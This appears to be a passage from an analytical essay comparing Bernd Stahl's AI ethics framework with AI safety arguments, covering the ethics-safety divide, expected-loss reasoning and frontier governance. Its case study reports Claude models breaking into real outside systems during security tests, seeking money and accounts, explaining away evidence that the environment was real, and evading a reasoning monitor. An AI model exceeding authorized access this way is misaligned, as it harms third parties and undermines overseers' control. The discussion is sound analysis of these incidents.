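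The best answer on Stahl's behalf is that AI companies are interested parties. Westerstrand and colleagues stress this, pointing out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned of existential risk while running a company whose mission is to build AGI, and that OpenAI called for regulation while lobbying to weaken parts of the EU's. Baum finds it plausible that making a product sound dangerously powerful could attract investors, but notes that doing so would go against corporations' long record of playing down the risks of what they sell. A suspicious motive is a reason to check a claim independently, but it does not show that the claim is false. Westerstrand and colleagues also accept that some people who argue that AI poses an existential risk believe it.

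Stahl's list of 39 issues includes "prioritisation of the 'wrong' problems" under uncertainty, but he never asks whether his own ranking might be an example of this.

### When speculation is worth doing

Stahl dismisses guesses about what a superintelligence would do, which is hard to reconcile with the anticipation that responsible research and innovation (RRI) requires. He also considers forecasting nearly hopeless, yet his ranking of the metaphysical issues depends on a forecast spanning decades.

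Some futures are too remote to think about usefully, so ethicists have to decide how far ahead to look. Defenders of anticipatory ethics, which tries to identify a technology's moral problems before they arrive, suggest considering only systems that are plausible extensions of present ones and operate in institutions roughly like today's. They also suggest asking what hazards would follow if such a system acquired a certain ability. Researchers who warned about biased machine learning took this approach, showing early how careless use would discriminate, so that developers could respond before the harm became as large as it might have been.

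By this test, an AI agent that carries out long tasks on real computer systems is a good subject. A machine with unknown motives and unlimited powers is a much worse one, and Stahl's complaint seems fair there. Many cases fall in between. It is easier to say something useful about future systems in advance the more they resemble current ones and the more likely the same companies are to build them. Both conditions are easier to believe after the results of 2026 than they were in 2021.

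Stahl's approach also corrects a weakness in some versions of the alignment argument, which infer extinction from the machine's properties alone, regardless of the laws, companies and users around it. He would insist on knowing who deploys the system, who can switch it off and who profits from leaving it on. These questions improve speculation about extinction, but they don't justify abandoning that speculation.

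### Low probability and large losses

Suppose that one hazard will certainly kill 100,000 people over the next fifty years, and that another has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people. These figures are invented. Multiplying each loss by its probability gives 100,000 expected deaths for the first hazard and 8 million for the second. The second hazard's expected loss is 80 times larger, and it remains larger as long as the hazard's probability is above 1 in 80,000.

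Someone who thinks AI is unlikely to cause extinction therefore still has to say roughly how unlikely. Stahl gives no figure. Even an expert consensus that the risk is minimal would not fully settle the matter because, as Baum points out, the experts may be wrong. The chance that they are wrong could easily exceed 1 in 80,000.

Critics have good reasons to distrust sums like this. If the probability were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the expected loss would be 8,000 deaths and the ranking would reverse. Nobody can use past cases to tell which figure is closer, because there is no record of machines causing extinctions. The same kind of argument also works for many far-fetched stories, provided the imagined loss is large enough.

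The effect of spending money is just as uncertain. Suppose a budget would prevent a fifth of the deaths from the first hazard, or 20,000. The same budget spent on the second might reduce the probability of extinction by one per cent of its value, saving 80,000 lives in expectation, or by a tenth of that, saving 8,000. It might also achieve nothing, or make things worse. Westerstrand and colleagues raise this kind of problem against longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. They argue that people predict badly and struggle to tell which actions would improve the future.

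Stahl could add that a sum of deaths leaves out discrimination, lost autonomy and most of what he means by flourishing. Together, these objections are enough to reject the calculation as a reason to put extinction first. But they don't justify giving extinction a low priority on the grounds that it is "distant" or "unlikely", since that judgment depends on the same unknown numbers.

### One case, two readings

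In 2026 Anthropic discovered that Claude models had broken into the real computer systems of outside organisations during security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three cases in July, and in September Anthropic added a fourth and published an assessment of the models' conduct. In the tests, which an outside partner had built, the models had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target. Their instructions said that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them online. As is standard for such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that protect Anthropic's released models.

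Someone using Stahl's ecosystem approach would look first at the arrangements around the models. One organisation built the tests and another ran them, and neither made sure that the environment was closed. The instructions didn't say which systems were off limits. Anthropic found the first three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed the batch containing the fourth, which dated from January. Stahl's "meta-responsibility" is meant to close gaps like this between organisations' duties. Anthropic thinks that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. It has since tightened its monitoring and set requirements for its testing partners.

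In July the company had leaned towards this reading and called the incidents closer to operational failures. It changed its mind after examining the models' behaviour more closely. Its researchers restarted the models from points partway through the record and changed the evidence available to them. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious case, had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. When the researchers made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the attack was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

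Anthropic concluded that the models had shown "recklessness" in pursuing the task and "biased reasoning", interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing. In a simulated version of the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models.

A separate incident helps in weighing the two readings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the internet. The testers had given it internet access on purpose, so correcting a configuration error would not have prevented these actions. The model's conduct can also weaken oversight of it. When Anthropic tested a new monitoring system that reads a model's written reasoning, the monitor missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led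 it to treat the environment as simulated.

The case supports some steps of the alignment argument more than others. Training had produced tendencies that the developers did not want, their tests before release had not shown how serious these were, and they could not find a single root cause. Mythos 5 also looked for money and accounts that would help it finish its task, a small example of how pursuing a goal can give a system reason to acquire resources. But Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to evade oversight, and nobody permanently lost control of anything.

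The incidents also involved no AGI, on any definition Stahl would accept. In his table, they would fit under security problems or unforeseeable adverse impacts, well away from the row that contains superintelligence. Alignment researchers would group them with superintelligence, because a system's tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence becomes more dangerous as the system becomes more capable.

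## Where does Stahl stand in the split between AI ethics and AI safety?

The two readings of the Anthropic incidents roughly match two research communities that seldom work together. Months before he began working on safety at OpenAI in 2022, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson assumed that "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant much the same thing. He later joked that he had since learned the two camps despise each other. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, retells the joke and thinks it exaggerated but partly true.

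### What each side holds against the other

Häggström, a mathematician who mostly sympathizes with AI safety, says the two fields differ mainly in emphasis. Researchers in both want AI to turn out well for society, but those in ethics focus on present systems and those in safety focus on AI that could compete with people for control.

The main complaint from the ethics side is that talk of extinction is a distraction. In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) argue that it diverts attention from harm AI is doing now and from whether societies are adopting AI fairly. They share Westerstrand and colleagues' worry about companies' conflicts of interest, and add that longtermism can justify sacrificing the interests of people alive today for distant goals. They still want existential risk taken seriously alongside other dangers. They also argue that people who never exist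 because AI has wiped out humanity are not wronged. That may be true, but the argument is weak because extinction would also kill everyone alive at the time.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make a different criticism in *AI going rogue?*, based on a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers about existential risk from AI. Many of the papers defined dangerous AI by its consciousness or self-awareness, and few discussed infrastructure, corporate power or politics. The reviewers want attention to move from the worst imaginable outcome to how AI is already embedded in society. That is close to Stahl's view, and their methods come partly from responsible research and innovation (RRI).

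Their sample leaves out much of the literature, though. They reviewed only peer-reviewed articles, even though they note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate. Their search also required phrases such as "existential risk" or "rogue AI", so it could have missed technical papers on why models pursue unintended goals. The alignment argument does not depend on machines being conscious, so their criticisms of these papers do not apply to it.

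Safety researchers also have complaints about ethicists. Häggström says that ethicists who dismiss existential risk rarely explain why, and that their counterarguments "tend to disintegrate upon closer inspection". His typical example is a panel debate he took part in, so his verdict is hardly independent. He had expected equal hostility from both sides, but found that the calls for the other camp to be quiet came overwhelmingly from ethicists. Engineers also complain that ethicists ask for "justice" or "inclusivity" without saying what anyone should change in a model. Stahl is open to that criticism, because flourishing is even harder to turn into a technical specification than fairness.

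### How little the two fields collaborate

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often members of the two fields write papers together. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept the 6,442 that matched a list of safety or ethics keywords and that a language model judged relevant. These papers had 20,690 authors. They then built a network linking co-authors, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

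In that network, 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field. Chains of up to five co-authorships connected 16.9 per cent of the possible pairs of a safety author and an ethics author, compared with the 21.5 per cent expected if the field labels had been assigned at random.

The split is real, but the headline figure makes it look cleaner than it is. Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 51 per cent had published work that matched keywords from both lists. Roytburg and Miller also stress that the links between the fields depend heavily on a few well-connected people, since the top 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the fields. Most of that dependence comes from the shape of the network and has little to do with ethics and safety, because the figure was still 52.9 per cent when they shuffled the labels at random. The network is also based on co-authorship,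 so it doesn't show who reads whom.

### Placing Stahl

Stahl's career and most of his topics place him on the ethics side. He discusses the split briefly, near his table of issues, citing Baum's *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Baum, who later assessed the risk of an AI takeover, called one faction "presentists", who focus on AI that exists or could exist within a few years, and the other "futurists", who focus on advanced AI that could equal or exceed human cognition. Stahl turns this division between groups of people into a timeline of issues, with the metaphysical ones last.

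Stahl leaves out what Baum wanted to do with the distinction. Baum thought the quarrel was a poor use of attention and proposed a different division, between "intellectualists", who develop AI because it is intellectually interesting, and "societalists", who want it to benefit society. Stahl is plainly a societalist, and so are most people who work on alignment.

Expected timelines for advanced AI have also shortened. Häggström advises dropping the labels "near-term" and "long-term" because, by 2024, many experts expected the critical advances within ten years. If the shortest of these forecasts are right, advanced AI already meets Baum's definition of a presentist concern.

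Stahl is more cautious than the critics who deny the existential threat outright, since he admits he cannot prove AGI impossible. Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield, is one of those critics. In 2023 leading AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Sharkey replied in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI* that AI posed many dangers but that there was "no existential threat or any evidence for one".

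Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing, told the same outlet that people should discuss and mitigate the risk of extinction, but she gave higher priority to people's misuse of AI. Stahl is closer to her than to Sharkey, although he does not ask anyone to mitigate the risks he calls metaphysical.

Other critics go further than Sharkey and call the whole idea a harmful ideology. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace much of AI safety to seven linked movements, including transhumanism and longtermism, and trace those movements to eugenics. Silva and Oduro (2026) build on this in *Whose Safety?*, arguing that the field's definition of safety determines whose suffering counts as catastrophe and whose counts as mere bias. None of the 2,182 safety papers they identified at ten conferences named Black communities in its abstract.

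Stahl's remark that people's guesses about superintelligence reveal their worldview loosely resembles this argument, but he doesn't accuse any movement of anything. He also gives reasons for discussing superintelligence, while some critics want the discussion to stop. A field's history cannot show whether a capable machine could escape control, though it may help explain why the field's members overlook certain people.

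### An objection that applies to both fields

In his 2021 paper on digital ecosystems, Stahl criticises computer ethics and the ethics of AI for focusing on a single technology. He thinks this tempts people to look for solutions in the technology too. He mentions researchers who work on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning, but does not single them out for criticism, and he does not discuss alignment.

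His objection still applies to both groups. One engineer might adjust a model until it selects men and women at equal rates, and another might train a model not to deceive its users. Their work changes the model, but not which organisation deploys it, what that organisation wants from it, or who can complain when it goes wrong.

Silva and Oduro's figures suggest how common this is. Automated metrics were part of the evidence in 93.8 per cent of the safety papers and 68.5 per cent of the ethics papers. Only 0.8 per cent of the safety papers and 4.8 per cent of the ethics papers drew on systems in use. A language model classified the papers from their titles and abstracts, so the percentages are approximate, but the pattern is clear enough. Ethics researchers do better by Stahl's standard, but few of them study deployed systems either, so he is at odds with much of his own field as well as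 with alignment research.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

The distraction claim assumes that the amount of attention is fixed, so that any attention safety gains is taken from ethics. Häggström points out that alarm about extinction might instead make people take all the consequences of AI more seriously, and some of the extra attention might go to ethics. Evidence is needed to determine which effect is larger.

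The best test so far is in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online survey experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Each participant in the main treatment groups read five headlines with short introductions on a single topic, either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

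On a five-point scale, the existential headlines increased AI's perceived capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms mostly held steady or rose slightly. In the third experiment, which measured all three ratings together, participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

One contrary result came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of tests, this drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). In the larger third experiment, the estimated effect was slightly positive, at 0.11. The earlier drop looks more like noise than distraction, though a small effect remains possible.

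The experiments tested only one form of the claim. Participants read a handful of headlines once, whereas the critics are worried about years of coverage. The main ratings also let participants express more concern about every risk at once, whereas a minister with time for one bill has to choose. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes draws the suitably modest conclusion that discussing long-term risks does not automatically draw attention away from present ones.

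Research output shows a similar pattern. Silva and Oduro found that safety grew from 34 papers in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of all papers at the ten conferences. Ethics grew from 318 papers to 1,213 and stayed between 5 and 7 per cent. Ethics did not shrink as safety overtook it, although nobody knows how fast it would have grown without the rise in safety research. Very little of this safety research was about catastrophe. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers dealt mainly with controlling AI systems, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk.

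The critics have a better case about companies' own rules. According to Silva and Oduro, the safety frameworks of leading developers mostly require action when a model crosses a threshold for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or loss of control. Only NVIDIA's and Cohere's have such a trigger for discrimination. If a model began rejecting Black applicants at twice the rate of white ones, most of these frameworks would not require the developer to do anything. That gap is serious, but it does not prove that talk of extinction distracted companies from discrimination, because they might have written no rules about it anyway.

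### Bridges between the fields

Several researchers have tried to bring the two sides together. In 2019, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that it was a mistake to see the two sets of issues as disconnected. Roytburg and Miller propose joint conference tracks and shared tests, such as one that requires a model to both resist manipulation and treat groups fairly. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) is more sceptical about merging the communities or their worldviews, since separate lines of inquiry may be worth keeping. It treats work on shared problems as a different way to connect the communities.

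In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) makes the most ambitious attempt to connect AI ethics and AI safety. She contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions interact and wear down a society's ability to recover until another shock causes an irreversible collapse.

She illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, surveillance is everywhere, and fake content has made it hard to know whom to trust. Attackers then use AI to shut down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, governments that no longer trust one another fail to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The story involves no superintelligence, and it differs from the gradual loss of control that Baum described,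 in which people hand the economy over to machines that outperform them. Here the catastrophe happens because society has become too fragile to cope with a crisis.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that shocks spread quickly, but it doesn't show that recovery becomes impossible, since most economies did recover. She also leaves open where the critical thresholds lie. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) adds that gradual scenarios, including hers, tend to assume steady technical progress and neglect how societies shape it, a criticism Stahl might have made himself. The accumulative route is a plausible hypothesis, but nobody has yet shown how likely it is.

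### Could Stahl's concerns add up to a catastrophe?

Nearly everything in Kasirzadeh's story has a counterpart in the middle part of Stahl's table, which covers the issues of living in a digital world, including concentrated power, harm to democracy, lack of trust and military use. Stahl's entry for unforeseeable impacts fairly describes what happens when the other issues interact, and he already expects such interactions in his ecosystem approach.

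If Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is right, some of the issues Stahl treats as nearer than superintelligence could themselves contribute to an existential risk. This is an inference from reading the two together, and neither of them says it about Stahl's table.

The inference is stronger for permanent oppression than for extinction. An existential catastrophe need not kill anyone. Suppose a small group used AI to watch everyone, control the economy and make its own removal impossible. People would survive, but few could flourish, so such a world would clearly fail Stahl's standard. Extinction is harder to infer from his list, because a collapse would have to leave no survivors able to rebuild.

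If the inference holds, it undermines Stahl's view of when existential risk could arise more than his choice of what to work on. He could keep working on democracy and corporate power, and would have another reason to do so. But he could no longer treat existential risk as something only AGI might bring, and he would need to ask which harms weaken a society's capacity to recover. Biased hiring is unjust whether or not it weakens that capacity. Calling every injustice existential would make the word useless for setting priorities, and Kasirzadeh herself says that not all social risks have existential implications.

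### Regulators, evaluators and the pace of development

Kasirzadeh thinks the two routes need different kinds of governance. For accumulating risks, she wants many bodies that monitor particular sectors and share what they learn, as financial regulators do. For a sudden catastrophe, she wants central control of advanced AI development, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation. Stahl's recommendations resemble the first approach, and proposals made for AI companies in 2026 resemble the second.

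Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out one such plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November 2026. He proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Companies have begun some of this voluntarily. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations to assess its work from inside the company.

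| | Stahl's recommendations | The 2026 proposals |
|---|---|---|
| What they cover | Particular settings in which people use AI | The few companies that train the most capable models |
| Who does the checking | A central body that supports existing regulators, and a digital officer in each firm | Outside testers and evaluators inside the company |
| What they assess | Effects on flourishing and human rights | Severe harm and loss of control |
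| The public's part | Regular involvement in decisions | Mostly reading published reports, some with redactions |

The two programmes overlap. Stahl's digital officer and an embedded evaluator would both work inside a company but independently of its interests, and both programmes call for assessment before harm occurs. A government office with enough expertise to understand frontier models could serve either programme.

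AI ethics and AI safety could also reinforce each other. Jecker and colleagues borrow a formula from hazard analysis: risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability. If better testing halved the hazard from a new model, and hospitals and power companies halved their vulnerability by keeping systems that work without AI, the risk would fall to a quarter of its original level. Either measure alone would only halve it. The two measures fall to different people, since outside testers can do little about a hospital's backup plans and health regulators have little influence over how a company trains its models.

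AI ethics and AI safety would compete over people, legislation and openness. Few specialists can examine the most capable models, and an equality regulator investigating hiring software would want to recruit some of them too. A law limited to frontier companies would not cover a small supplier whose software screens job applicants, but legislators who had just passed it might feel they had dealt with AI.

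Openness is the hardest to reconcile. Embedded evaluators see confidential material on condition that companies may redact some of what the evaluators publish, as Anthropic did with much of METR's evidence. Stahl wants the public to take part in decisions, which people can't do properly if they never see the evidence. A pause of 60 to 90 days might be long enough to test a model, but it is very short for a public consultation. Amodei's plan also wouldn't give the public a say in whether companies should build such models at all, as Stahl's approach would.
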